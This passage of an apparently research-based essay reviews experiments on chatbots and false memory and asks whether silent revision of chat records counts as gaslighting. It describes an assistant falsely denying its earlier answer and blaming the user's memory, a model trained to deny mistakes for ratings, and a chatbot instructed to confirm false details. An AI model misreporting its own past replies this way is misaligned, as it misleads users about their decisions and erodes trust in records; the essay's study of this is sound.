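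Personal importance probably helps people notice changes, as the 10% rate for their own misbehavior suggests. But people know what they have done without consulting a questionnaire. Someone who cares a great deal about her tenancy may still not remember the notice period, and may have written it in the chat precisely so that she could forget it. A long conversation about a bereavement or an illness might be different, because the person may have reread the replies many times, but none of these experiments tested anything like that.

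The results suggest that if the tenant reopens the chat just to copy the figure, she will miss the change more often than not. She would have a much better chance of catching a change that reversed the advice, such as from "you can leave early" to "you can't". These predictions are based on related cases and could easily be wrong, since the share of changes that went undetected ranged from about 11% for recent witness statements to 91% for AI replies.

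These experiments provide little evidence about trust. They measured whether people noticed the changes, what they accepted and what they later remembered. The closest measure of trust comes from Pereira and colleagues, who asked people in Experiment 2 how much they had relied on their list and how much on their own memory. Those who had learned of the earlier tampering did not report relying on the list any less, though they accepted fewer false words from it. People do not always judge their own reliance accurately, and one question at the end of a single online session is weak evidence about months of using an assistant.

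### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would alter real chat replies and follow people long enough to measure any change in their trust. Researchers could run it on their own chat application, connected to a commercial model, with people who already use assistants regularly. For a month, participants would use the application for their own questions and a few set tasks, such as choosing between phone contracts with different notice periods. They would agree in advance to a study that withheld some details of its purpose.

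Each set task would leave the participant with an answer needed later. Before they came back for it, the software would treat the reply in one of four ways, chosen at random for each person:

1. It leaves the reply alone.
2. It changes one detail and mentions nothing.
3. It changes the detail and displays a notice beside the reply.
4. It changes the detail, displays the notice and lets the participant open the earlier version.

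Half the participants would return after a day and the other half after three weeks. Each change would replace a detail rather than add one, because adding a word to a list leaves the original in place. Some changes would alter a figure and others the advice.

Researchers would first record what people did, before asking them anything. Did they use the new figure, check the contract or complain? Questions would come afterwards and move from general to specific, as in the word-list experiments. Participants would also judge a mixture of changed and unchanged passages, which makes it possible to separate discernment from suspicion. A standard measure is:

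d′ = z(share of changed passages called changed) − z(share of unchanged passages called changed)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Suppose that without a notice, people flag 60% of the changed passages and 10% of the unchanged ones. d′ is then about 1.5. If a notice raises these figures to 80% and 30%, d′ is about 1.4. People would catch more changes, but only because they had become more suspicious of every passage. When memories are three weeks old, people should no longer accept nearly all the unchanged passages, so this test could reveal what the word lists could not.

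Researchers would need to measure trust separately, and behavior would be better evidence than a questionnaire. For epistemic trust, they could count how often participants check the assistant's later answers against a source. For self-trust, when a participant's memory and the record disagree, they could ask the participant to choose between them and offer a small bonus for choosing correctly. They would also ask participants who noticed a discrepancy whether they blamed themselves, the model or the software. The apologies in the sticker experiment suggest that many would blame themselves.

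A change that nobody notices can't lower trust at the time, although it can cause a wrong decision. So the researchers would eventually have to tell everyone about the changes and keep measuring trust for a few more weeks. They could then see whether people who learned of a silent change lost more trust than people who had seen a notice from the start, and whether access to the earlier version helped them regain it.

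To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in noticing from 50% to 65% between two groups, the experiment would need about 170 people in each. Comparing all four groups separately at both delays would take about 1,400 people in total. That is more than any of the experiments above used, but a company with millions of users could easily recruit that many.

Ethics would limit such an experiment more than cost would. Researchers could not reasonably falsify the record of someone's actual notice period or medication, so they would have to make the changes in set tasks, and the results would apply least to the conversations people care about most. To learn about those conversations, providers could study changes that have already happened, such as the loss of ChatGPT's version arrows in August 2026. If the fault reached some accounts before others, OpenAI could, without deceiving anyone,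 compare how the two groups used their old chats in the following weeks.

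## Experiments on what people remember after talking with a chatbot

An assistant can mislead people about the past without altering any record. For example, the assistant first told the tenant that the notice period was 60 days. If she later asks what it told her and it replies "30 days, as I said before", her old chat still shows 60, but she may come to remember reading 30.

Psychologists call it the misinformation effect when a suggestion made after an event alters what people report of it. In a classic experiment by Loftus and Palmer, described in *Visual memory*, people watched films of car crashes and estimated the cars' speed. They said 32 miles per hour when asked how fast the cars were going when they "contacted" each other, and 41 when the question used "smashed" instead. *Time in mind*, a review of research on memory and time, gives three possible explanations. The suggestion may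 overwrite the original memory. Both may survive, with the suggestion coming to mind more easily. Or people may remember both but be wrong about where the false one came from. If the second or third explanation is right, the tenant's memory of 60 still exists, and seeing the original reply might bring it back.

### Witnesses questioned by a chatbot

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested whether a chatbot could give people false memories. They showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery, had them play Pac-Man for a few minutes, and divided them into four groups of 50. One group answered 25 yes-or-no questions in an online survey. Five of the questions contained a falsehood. For example, a question about a camera mentioned where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had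 come on foot. The second group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, and the third from a GPT-4 chatbot that also commented on each answer. The fourth group skipped this stage. Everyone then took a memory test, and all but six took it again a week later.

The researchers had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to confirm the false answers, so when someone agreed that there was a camera by the car, it told them they were correct and added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle.

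| | False details accepted at once | After a week | Confidence at once (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, not of people. On average, someone in the GPT-4 group accepted 1.82 of the five.

The scripted chatbot did not reliably distort people's memories more than the survey did, so the chat format by itself seems to matter little. The GPT-4 chatbot distorted them more than either, probably because it agreed with people's mistakes and elaborated on them. An ordinary assistant has no instructions to do this, but it might do something similar by agreeing when the tenant asks, "You told me 30, right?"

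A week later, the gap between the GPT-4 group and the group without questioning had shrunk from 26 percentage points to 16. The GPT-4 group had hardly changed, while the other group accepted almost twice as many false details as before. Some of these may have come from the first memory test, which included questions about things that were not in the video, such as a robber's tattoo.

The confidence averages are hard to interpret because they include people who had no false memories. Each false memory scored 1, 2 or 3, so an average of 0.48 is possible only if those people counted as zero. The GPT-4 group's average was twice as high, probably in part because more of its members had at least one false memory. It was still higher after a week, at 1.12 against 0.68.

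One exchange in the experiment resembles the false denial that a bad summary can cause. A participant told the GPT-4 chatbot that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have" and that only a few people had noticed the detail. The participant later reported seeing a tattoo. They might have reported one anyway, but the chatbot had cited a record they could not inspect. The tenant would be in the same position if the assistant cited a summary she can't open.

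Distrusting the assistant may not do much to prevent false memories. How trustworthy people considered the AI did not significantly predict how many false memories they formed, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect.

### Discussions, summaries and edited pictures

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) used written material rather than a robbery video. Its 180 participants read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an AI-generated summary of the article, others discussed it with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and a control group did neither. The summary and the chatbot each had an honest version and a misleading one that mixed false points with true ones.

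People who had talked with the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. According to the study's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026) reports in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment can't show that a wrong summary is harmless. But it suggests that a wrong figure in ChatGPT's memory summary would distort the tenant's memory less than a conversation in which the assistant kept using that figure.

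The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in their true memories than the honest versions did. Chan and colleagues found no such difference, so it is unclear whether a misleading conversation makes people doubt their accurate memories. Hedrih points out that the later experiment tested memory only immediately afterwards, and only for material with no personal importance to the participants.

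Experiments with pictures more closely resemble a changed record, because people see an original and then an altered copy. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images. After a break, a control group saw the same images again, and other groups saw versions that AI had edited, animated or both. Some edits added soldiers to a scene or removed visible effects of climate change. People who saw edited images turned into videos reported 2.05 times as many false memories of the originals as the control group, and were 1.19 times as confident in those memories.

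These figures come from the most effective combination, so they probably overstate the effect of a small edit to a still picture. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of research on manipulated media, cites work in which doctored photos had a small but consistent effect on what people believed about past events. The 2024 experiment also didn't use participants' own pictures. But the researchers describe an everyday version of the problem, in which a phone's automatic filter removes bystanders from a photo and doesn't keep the original. Someone who later checks the photo to remember who was there would get the wrong answer.

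Telling people afterwards that they have received false information helps, as it did in the experiments with altered word lists. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, had 309 people watch four similar surveillance videos and later exposed them to false details. A warning after the false details made people less likely to accept them in a recognition test. This is relevant to chat logs because someone who has asked about her lease in four similar conversations could easily mix them up. But *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, a review of earlier experiments, concludes that warnings rarely eliminate the effect of false details, especially plausible ones. If a service told the tenant in May that it had misquoted itself in April, she might still remember the number as 30.

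### When a chatbot supplies details and when it asks for them

*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) let GPT-4 make its own mistakes, whereas the researchers in the experiments above chose the false details. The 28 participants watched a 36-second video of an apparent robbery and then used GPT-4 to write a witness statement. About half used GPT-4 as it was, and the rest used a version told to ask open questions, such as what color a car was, and to avoid leading ones. An hour after writing their statements, both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on a test of the facts. Everyone used GPT-4, so the scores don't show whether it helped or harmed people's memories.

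In interviews, people who had used ordinary GPT-4 described catching obvious inventions, such as sounds in a silent video. They were much less sure when it gave the wrong number of people or color of clothing, and they usually blamed their own poor memory. One participant suspected that GPT-4 had added some details, but said "I just didn't know how to correct it". An incorrect notice period of 30 days is the same kind of error as a wrong number or color, because nothing about it looks odd.

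A chatbot can also strengthen memory. In Dando and Adam (2025), *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, 90 mock witnesses saw an event. Ten minutes later, a third of them answered brief questions from the ChatCharlie chatbot, a third answered a human interviewer, and the rest were not interviewed. In a full interview a week later, the ChatCharlie group recalled 56.7 correct details on average, compared with 52.5 for those who had talked to a human and 38.2 for those with no early interview. The ChatCharlie group did not make significantly more errors.

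ChatCharlie collected people's answers about an event without telling them what had happened, so they practiced recalling it in their own words. If the assistant had asked the tenant on the first evening to type her notice period from memory, she would probably remember the figure of 60 more firmly and could compare it with the later figure of 30.

People more often ask an assistant for the answer, and they can remember less as a result. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people worked from a set of documents, with or without a language model. Among those who had enough time, people who could use the model throughout scored 2.03 on recall of the documents, compared with 2.99 for people without it. Under time pressure, the two groups' recall did not differ significantly.

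### Who had the idea

People who work with a chatbot may also lose track of which ideas were their own. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) measured how often this failure of source memory occurs.

The 184 participants each came up with 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans, then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini for half the ideas and half the sentences, so some work was entirely their own, some came from the chatbot at both stages, and some was mixed. About a week later, the researchers showed them the sentences among others they had never seen. For each sentence they recognized, participants said whether the idea and the wording had been their own or had come with the AI's help. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that a memory test was coming.

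| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Confidence in that answer (0 to 100) | Correct about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of correctly identifying an idea's source were 95% lower when the idea was the AI's and the sentence the person's own, and 86% lower when it was the other way round. The odds of being right are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 95% drop in the odds is a smaller drop in the percentage:

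1. For work that was entirely their own, people were right 92.4% of the time. The odds are 0.924 ÷ 0.076, or about 12.2 to 1.
2. Odds 95% lower are 12.2 × 0.05, or about 0.61 to 1.
3. To turn odds back into a percentage, divide them by themselves plus one: 0.61 ÷ 1.61 is about 38%.

The same calculation with 86% gives about 63%, close to the 64.0% in the table. For the source of the sentence, the odds fell by 65% when only the idea came from the AI and by 63% when only the sentence did.

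Random guessing would be right half the time, so 37.7% is worse than chance. When people had written the sentence themselves, they claimed about three in five of the AI's ideas as their own. One likely reason is that the test showed the sentence but not the original idea, so people who recognized their own wording may have assumed the idea was theirs too. That assumption fails only when the idea and the wording came from different sources, which matches the pattern in the table.

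People's confidence hardly reflected these errors. Between the first two rows of the table, accuracy about the idea's source fell by 55 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 5 points. When participants estimated at the end how many answers they had got right, their estimates averaged 1.12 times their real scores for ideas and 1.06 times for sentences.

The tenant's chat is mixed work of this kind, because she pasted in the lease and perhaps mentioned a figure, and the assistant wrote the explanation. The experiment was about inventing ideas, and people may find it easier to remember who told them a fact they needed. But she has three weeks to forget, while the participants had one.

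### Suggestion and confusion of source

The two effects would mislead the tenant differently. If the assistant tells her it said 30 and she comes to remember 30, suggestion has changed the content of her memory. If she remembers 60 but thinks the landlord told her, she has the right number but the wrong source. Chan and colleagues mainly tested the first effect, and Zindulka and colleagues tested the second. Neither experiment measured silent revision directly, because neither changed a stored record. The witnesses in Chan and colleagues' experiment had no recording to check, and Zindulka and colleagues withheld the chat logs to test memory alone.

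With the logs, participants could have looked up who wrote what. But after a silent revision, the tenant would be checking altered text for an answer she already couldn't remember.

People who misremember who said what can also suspect a revision that never happened. Suppose the tenant wrote "I think it's 60 days" on the first evening and the assistant correctly replied that her lease required 30. Three weeks later, she is sure the assistant said 60. When she finds 30 in its reply, she concludes, sincerely but wrongly, that someone has changed the chat. Some forum posts about rewritten replies may have begun this way, but a provider could check only if it had kept the original text.

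The transcript normally marks who wrote each message, so the tenant could look a few lines up and see that she had written the 60 herself. A summary or stored memory may not record who supplied a fact, so "Notice period: 60 days" could be what the lease says, what the assistant calculated or what the tenant guessed. Even when the speakers are marked, people can miss who said what, because they tend to search for the reply they remember instead of rereading the whole exchange.

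Users who forget who said what cannot rely on the assistant to tell them. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models a series of word pairs, some supplied by the user and some completed by the model. When asked later in the conversation, the models correctly identified the source of 66% of the user's words and 48% of their own. Guessing between the two possible sources would be right about half the time. Leading assistants use larger models, which may do better.

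An assistant may also misstate what the user said. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, gives an example from his own work. He told a model that he would rejoin his code to a larger framework in future, but needed to get away from it that day. The model appeared to agree, beginning its reply with "Got it", but its plan ruled out rejoining the two later. When he showed the exchange to models from ten families, none identified the error without help. This is weak evidence about how often such errors occur, since Bensen chose the example and judged all the answers himself. But it shows how a user who skims the reply could come away with a wrong idea of what they had decided, even though their own message is still on the screen.

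*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) presents a thought experiment about a man called LLM-Otto, who relies on a chatbot's record of their past conversations to remind him of his favorite places in New York. The company then moves the record behind a paywall, and the chatbot answers from general knowledge, naming popular places he has never visited. He may come to remember visiting them. The record itself is unchanged, but he has lost access to it, and the chatbot's answer sounds the same as before.

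The two effects can also reinforce each other. The assistant says 30, the tenant accepts it, and a few weeks later she remembers the figure but not where she got it. If she believes she read it in the lease, she has no reason to check the lease. Researchers studying silent revision would therefore need to ask participants both what the figure was and where they first saw it. If they asked only for the figure, they couldn't distinguish someone who would answer "30, in the lease" from someone who would answer "30, but only because the assistant told me yesterday", even though the first person has a more serious problem.

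## Whether silent revision counts as gaslighting

If the assistant insists that it said 30 all along, the tenant may well complain that it is gaslighting her. The word comes from *Gas Light*, a 1938 play by Patrick Hamilton in which a husband spends his evenings secretly searching the attic for a murdered woman's rubies. Manne (2023) recounts in *Moral Gaslighting* that the husband also hides household objects and accuses his wife, Bella, of stealing them. She comes to doubt herself so much that when she works out where he goes at night, she thinks she must be mad.

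The hidden objects are the nearest thing in the play to a silent revision. The husband changes something, conceals the change and then blames Bella for it. A service that silently revises a chat has done the first two of these things but not necessarily the third, and it may have had a harmless reason. Philosophers disagree about which parts of the husband's behavior are essential to gaslighting, and their answers differ most clearly when applied to specific cases. Here are three versions of the tenant's story:

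- Summary error: the service compacts her chat, and the summary wrongly gives the notice period as 30 days. The assistant drafts her letter using 30 and doesn't mention its earlier answer.
- False denial: the summary contains the same error, but this time she asks, "Didn't you tell me 60?" The assistant replies that it said 30 from the start and that she may be misremembering.
- Cover-up: her lease required only 30 days, but the assistant told her 60. She copied 60 into her letter and paid a month's rent she didn't owe. When she complains, the company has already changed the old reply to 30 to avoid blame, and its support staff tell her that replies never change.

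The first two could happen with the compaction methods already in use. The cover-up is purely hypothetical.

### What the gaslighter is trying to do

Most later work starts from the philosopher Kate Abramson's *Turning Up the Lights on Gaslighting* (2014). Abramson calls gaslighting a form of emotional manipulation in which the gaslighter tries, "consciously or not", to make someone feel that her perceptions, memories or beliefs are baseless, and typically that she is crazy. He can't tolerate her disagreement, so he tries to leave her with "nowhere left to stand from which to disagree" (quoted in Spear, *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting*, 2019).

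One of Abramson's main examples is a scene from the 1952 film *Pat and Mike*. Pat, a golfer, has just lost a close tournament, and her fiancé, Collier, wants her to give up her career and marry him. He offers no evidence that she is a poor golfer. He suggests that she let him take charge, and when she asks for time to think, he tells her not to "think it under" and opens his newspaper. Abramson sees this as a demand that Pat see things his way, with an implied threat that he will leave her if she doesn't.

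On this account, neither the summary error nor the false denial is gaslighting, because nobody is trying to undermine the tenant's confidence. The assistant says 30 because that is the figure in the summary. The words "consciously or not" cover a husband who won't admit to himself what he is doing, but he still has to be trying to do it. A model that had learned in training to deny its mistakes, because users then gave it better ratings, would be a harder case, since its denials would serve a purpose even though no one had chosen that purpose.

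Whether the cover-up counts as gaslighting depends on what the company does when people object. Its ultimate goal is to avoid blame, but it could still be gaslighting if it undermines users' confidence to do so, as the husband undermined his wife's to get the rubies. If the company changes the figure and hopes nobody notices, it is deceiving the tenant without attacking her judgment. If it trains support staff to treat everyone who complains as confused, it comes much closer to Abramson's description. Abramson might still hesitate to call the company itself a gaslighter. Her 2024 book treats gaslighting as "a form of interpersonal interaction", according to Indiana University's *On Gaslighting*, so the support agent may fit the term better.

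### Disagreeing with a source one trusts

Spear accepts that the gaslighter must aim to undermine his victim, but he thinks Abramson pays too little attention to evidence and trust. In the 1944 film version of *Gas Light*, Gregory makes it look as if his wife, Paula, has been moving and stealing objects, which gives her seemingly good reasons to distrust her memory. Spear sees no reason to deny that this would be gaslighting even if Gregory never threatened her. An altered transcript would be the same kind of fabricated evidence.

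According to Spear, it is reasonable to trust your own perception, memory and reasoning without any special argument, but evidence can defeat that trust. If a close friend says you have been forgetting things lately and should see a doctor, you ought to take it seriously. To the victim, gaslighting can look just like the friend's warning. She trusts both herself and the person contradicting her, and she can't keep trusting both. The dispute is also about her own competence, so she can't rely on that competence to settle it without arguing in a circle.

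A little arithmetic shows how much can depend on her trust in the other side. Suppose the tenant thinks her memory of such a figure is right 80% of the time and the assistant's account of its own replies is right 95% of the time. They disagree, and one of them is right:

1. The chance that her memory is right and the assistant wrong is 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04.
2. The chance that her memory is wrong and the assistant right is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19.
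3. The chance that she is the one who is right is therefore 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17%.

She would be reasonable to back down, although she is right in the case of the false denial. If she knew that summaries can garble figures and put the assistant's reliability at 70%, the same calculation would give her a 63% chance of being right. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two make mistakes independently, but it shows why silence about compaction matters. Without knowing about compaction, she overestimates the assistant's reliability and so underestimates her own.

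Philosophers call information of this kind an undercutting defeater. Learning that a website is full of errors removes the reason for believing a date on it, without showing that the date is wrong. Learning how compaction works likewise removes the reason for believing the assistant's claim that it said 30. An export or shared link from the first evening could go further and settle who was right.

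Spear adds that people should stop trusting their own judgment only for reasons that bear on its reliability. If the tenant concedes because the removal van is booked and she wants the letter finished, she has a practical reason to stop arguing but no reason to think her memory is poor.

On Spear's account, the false denial puts the tenant in much the same position as a victim of gaslighting, at least over one figure, but there is no gaslighter. The cover-up could count as gaslighting if the company wants users to distrust themselves. Spear also notes that gaslighting fails once the victim seriously doubts the gaslighter's credibility. Many people already doubt what chatbots tell them, which gives them some protection. They are probably less suspicious of a saved chat, because it looks like a record rather than an opinion.

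### Gaslighting without intent

Kirk-Giannini's *Dilemmatic Gaslighting* (2023) drops the requirement that the gaslighter intend to manipulate anyone. Bella can believe her husband and conclude that something is badly wrong with her mind, or she can refuse to believe him, which will probably end the marriage. Kirk-Giannini argues that this dilemma, and the harm to her if she trusts him, make the case one of gaslighting. He gives the example of a woman whose colleagues dismiss her account of sexual harassment at work. They may have no plan to manipulate her, but many people would still say they were gaslighting her, and intentions are hard to prove in any case.

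In its current form, set out by Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Gaslighting and Epistemic Competence*, the theory has four conditions. Person A gaslights person B about a claim if:

1. A intentionally communicates the claim to B.
2. B knows, and A is in a position to know, that if the claim is true, B has good reason to think she lacks competence in some area.
3. A does not know the claim to be true, and does not know that B lacks that competence.
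4. B gives A's word significant weight.

The 2023 version required the threatened competence to be basic, such as the ability to see what is in front of you. This excluded ordinary disagreements, such as a paleontologist calling a colleague's theory of dinosaur extinction implausible. But *Gaslighting and Peer Disagreement* (Hill, 2024) gives a counterexample. Paula believes that her academic field discriminates against women. Her peers know she is right, but they tell her that women can't do the advanced statistics needed to judge the evidence, and she begins to doubt that she can. Advanced statistics is not a basic competence, yet this looks like gaslighting.

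Kirk-Giannini agreed and removed the word "basic". The revised account depends on how strongly the claim, if true, would show that the person is incompetent. An error in a long calculation is very weak evidence of incompetence, because good mathematicians make such errors too. But if someone insists that the large yellow vase you are looking at in good light is blue, and you are wrong about its color even once, that would suggest a problem with your eyes.

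A mistake would be stronger evidence of failing memory in some versions of the tenant's case than in others. In the false denial, she is recalling a number she read once, three weeks ago. People often forget such numbers, so a mistake would be poor evidence that her memory is failing. In the cover-up, she copied the figure from the screen straight into her letter. If the screen showed 30, she looked at one two-digit number, typed another, and then planned her move around the wrong one. That is more like the vase, and support staff who tell her that the reply never changed are giving her a real reason to worry about herself. On Kirk-Giannini's account, this is probably gaslighting, whether or not the company wanted her to worry.

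The false denial would be a stronger case of gaslighting if she had read the 60 ten minutes earlier, or if the assistant went on to list other things she had supposedly got wrong. The first condition would still be a problem, because it is unclear whether a language model intentionally communicates anything. The third would be met, because a model relying on a faulty summary doesn't know that its claim is true, whether or not it has beliefs. An assistant that looked up the original reply before contradicting her could know what it had said. If it knew that she had misremembered, telling her so would not be gaslighting.

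The summary error does not meet the second condition. If the assistant now uses 30 and says nothing about the past, the tenant can assume that it has changed its answer.

### Power and norms

The sociologist Paige Sweet's 2019 account treats unequal power as central to gaslighting. Manne quotes Sweet's definition of gaslighting as psychological abuse "aimed at making victims seem or feel 'crazy'", which often relies on the association of women with irrationality. *Workplace gaslighting*, a paper on organizational research, summarizes the sociological view as one in which gaslighters exploit existing inequalities of gender, race and class. Scientific American's *How Gaslighting Manipulates Reality* describes 122 interviews that Sweet later carried out with people who answered social media advertisements and considered themselves targets. Such interviews are a good source on what gaslighting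 feels like and how it develops, but they can't establish which cases count as gaslighting, because the participants decided for themselves that they were targets.

An assistant's provider has a good deal of power over the tenant because it may hold the only copy of the original reply and it decides what support staff may tell her. But that power alone is not the kind of inequality Sweet means. Sweet's kind would be present if support staff told an elderly tenant that people her age often mix up figures, or assumed that someone writing in a second language had misread the reply. Sweet's definition also requires an aim, so it excludes the summary error and the false denial.

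Manne argues that gaslighting can also make people feel morally at fault. Debra Newell found prison records and arrest warrants showing that her husband, John Meehan, was a con man. Without ever calling her crazy, he made her feel that a good wife would forgive him, and she went back. In the cover-up, a support agent could do something similar by telling the tenant that it is unfair to accuse hardworking staff of tampering. She might drop her complaint to avoid being unfair, even though she still remembers the 60.

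Manne also accepts that gaslighting can be purely structural, with no individual gaslighter, which Abramson and Sweet reject. If she is right, a false denial might qualify even though nobody intended it. The assistant confidently contradicts the user, who can't find an earlier version in the interface or a warning on the help page that summaries can be wrong. Everything the user consults therefore suggests that the mistake is their own. This argument extends Manne's idea to software, and one bad summary wouldn't be enough to make it convincing.

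Other philosophers explain gaslighting through norms, the standards by which people judge whether someone is entitled to be heard. Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, argues that gaslighting aims at domination and succeeds only when the victim gives in because she has lost her self-respect. Rosenhagen (2026) calls gaslighting "normative manipulation" and offers a "norm-relative success account", which suggests that an attempt counts as gaslighting only if it works. On Bagnoli's view, a company that only wanted to avoid paying a refund would probably not be gaslighting, however dishonest it was. If the tenant was sure of herself and just gave up on the refund, the attempt would have failed.

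### How a trusted person teaches self-doubt

The accounts above are about what gaslighting is. Klein, Wood and Bartz (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Studying the Phenomenon of Gaslighting*, try to explain how it works. They start from the idea that the mind constantly predicts what will happen next and learns when its predictions fail. People rely on those close to them to confirm their view of themselves and the world, and this gives a gaslighter "epistemic leverage". McGill's *Researchers delve into how gaslighting works* (2025) describes roughly this sequence:

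1. Someone you trust behaves in a way you didn't expect.
2. They suggest that you are surprised because your grip on reality is poor.
3. They do this again and again, until you come to believe it.

In the summary error, the tenant is surprised but gets no explanation. In the false denial, the assistant also explains the surprise by blaming her memory, but only once. She would need many similar experiences before she drew a general conclusion about herself. That could happen to someone who keeps a single long chat for months, since every compaction could introduce an error. The cover-up would fit this account of gaslighting if she complained repeatedly and staff she trusted kept giving her the same answer.

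Klein, Wood and Bartz describe gaslighting as manipulation, so they would presumably not apply the word to an accident. But the learning they describe doesn't obviously depend on the other party's motives. A person who gets the same surprises and explanations from a faulty program could learn the same lesson. She may not even need the explanations, since most people who spotted an answer altered with a hidden sticker blamed themselves without prompting.

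There is little evidence for the model so far. Its hypotheses are drawn from established theories in psychology, and Klein told McGill that he hopes future research will validate its components. In an earlier study, *A qualitative analysis of gaslighting in romantic relationships* (Klein, Li and Wood, 2023), the same group asked 65 people who believed that a partner had gaslighted them to describe what happened. Their descriptions can suggest a mechanism, but they can't test whether repeated surprise causes self-doubt, because the study had no comparison group and participants were recalling events they had already interpreted as gaslighting. In a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Klein wrote that the scientific study of gaslighting is "still in its infancy".

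It is also uncertain whether an assistant can count as a close other. Klein thinks anyone could become a target if they trust the wrong person, but he is talking about people one trusts or loves. The tenant consults her assistant about a lease and may not feel that kind of trust or love for it.

### Which accounts count which version

| Account | Summary error | False denial | Cover-up |
|---|---|---|---|
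| Abramson | No | No, because nobody is trying to discredit her | Only if the company sets out to discredit people who object |
| Spear | No | No, though she faces the victim's dilemma | Only if the company wants users to distrust themselves |
| Kirk-Giannini | No | Perhaps, if the memory is fresh and the model can communicate intentionally | Probably, because she copied the figure directly |
| Sweet | No | No | Only if staff use their power to make her seem irrational |
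| Manne | Probably not | Perhaps, as part of a wider pattern | Yes, if staff make her feel at fault for doubting them |
| Bagnoli | No | No | Only if the company seeks domination and she gives in |
| Klein, Wood and Bartz | No | Not from a single denial | If it is repeated by someone she trusts |

An ordinary silent revision isn't clearly gaslighting under any of these accounts. Even in the cover-up, changing the figure is only preparation. The cover-up might count as gaslighting once someone uses the changed record to tell her that she is wrong about her own experience.

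### Whether to use the word

A critic of applying the term to software can point out that the summary error and the false denial were unintentional, and that the assistant has no relationship with the tenant to exploit. Gaslighting is also usually a pattern. *Post-truth Politics and Collective Gaslighting* calls it a process rather than an incident, and the tenant received only one false reply about the lease.

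People already apply the word "gaslighting" to many things. Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2022, after searches for it rose by 1,740%. *Gaslighting* (2026), an issue of the journal *Social Research*, includes essays that apply it to judges who hide their political commitments and to Western institutions that told Eastern Europeans in the 1990s that things were getting better. A Tom's Guide headline, *AI isn’t gaining consciousness — it’s just gaslighting you*, applies it to long, emotional conversations in which chatbots talk of spirals and hidden knowledge. Abramson objects to stretching it to cover dismissal, shaming and betrayal, according to Publishers Weekly's *On Gaslighting*.

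Researchers haven't agreed on a meaning either. *An Interdisciplinary Review of the Gaslighting Literature and Future Research Agenda* covers 266 articles published between 1969 and 2025 and finds that the term's boundaries are still unclear in research on organizations. Another review, *Defining Gaslighting in Gender-Based Violence*, finds that writers most often explained it as manipulation (30 times, compared with 12 for epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower). If manipulation is central to the common meaning, a summarizer's accidental error doesn't fit it well.

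The objection about relationships is weaker than it looks. Stanford (2026) reports that chatbots have become confidants, therapists and, for some people, intimate partners. Someone who has talked to an assistant every night since a bereavement has more reason than the tenant to be shaken by a denial. Gaslighting also may not require a personal bond. *Post-truth politics and collective gaslighting* (2021) argues that political deception can undermine people's trust in their own judgment, much as gaslighting does. A support policy that gives thousands of users the same false assurance is closer to political deception than to deception within a marriage.

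The lack of intent is a stronger objection to calling silent revision gaslighting, but it doesn't excuse the company. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) argues that AI companies are morally responsible when using their chatbots leads to harm, because they can monitor use and keep some control over the chatbots after release, even if they can't control every output. By that reasoning, a provider may be excused the first time a bad summary makes its assistant falsely deny something in the chat, but it has much less excuse after several hundred complaints if it could have made the assistant check the original chat and chose not to.

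That is negligence, and it can be serious without being gaslighting. The tenant would do better to report a "false denial", because the company can check whether the assistant contradicted its own earlier reply, whereas it could answer an accusation of gaslighting by saying that nobody meant to mislead her. The plainer term leaves out the effect on her, so she should mention that too. "Gaslighting" is best kept for cases like the cover-up, in which people who know the record has changed tell her that it hasn't.

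Kirk-Giannini's practical advice is useful whether or not one calls silent revision gaslighting. He suggests asking whether you are in a position to know better before challenging someone's account of their own experience. After a compaction, an assistant usually isn't. It could say that its summary gives 30, that it can't see the original reply, and that the user may be right.

### A chatbot that denies approving a holiday

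Software engineers can treat a false denial as a fault without deciding whether it is gaslighting. Liao, Bellemans and colleagues (2026) catalogued ways that systems built on generative AI can harm people's privacy in *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI*, so that engineers can check their own designs for them. They extended LINDDUN, an established framework that sorts privacy threats into seven types, partly by examining a chatbot that answers employees' questions about company policy and their own records, such as how many vacation days they have left.

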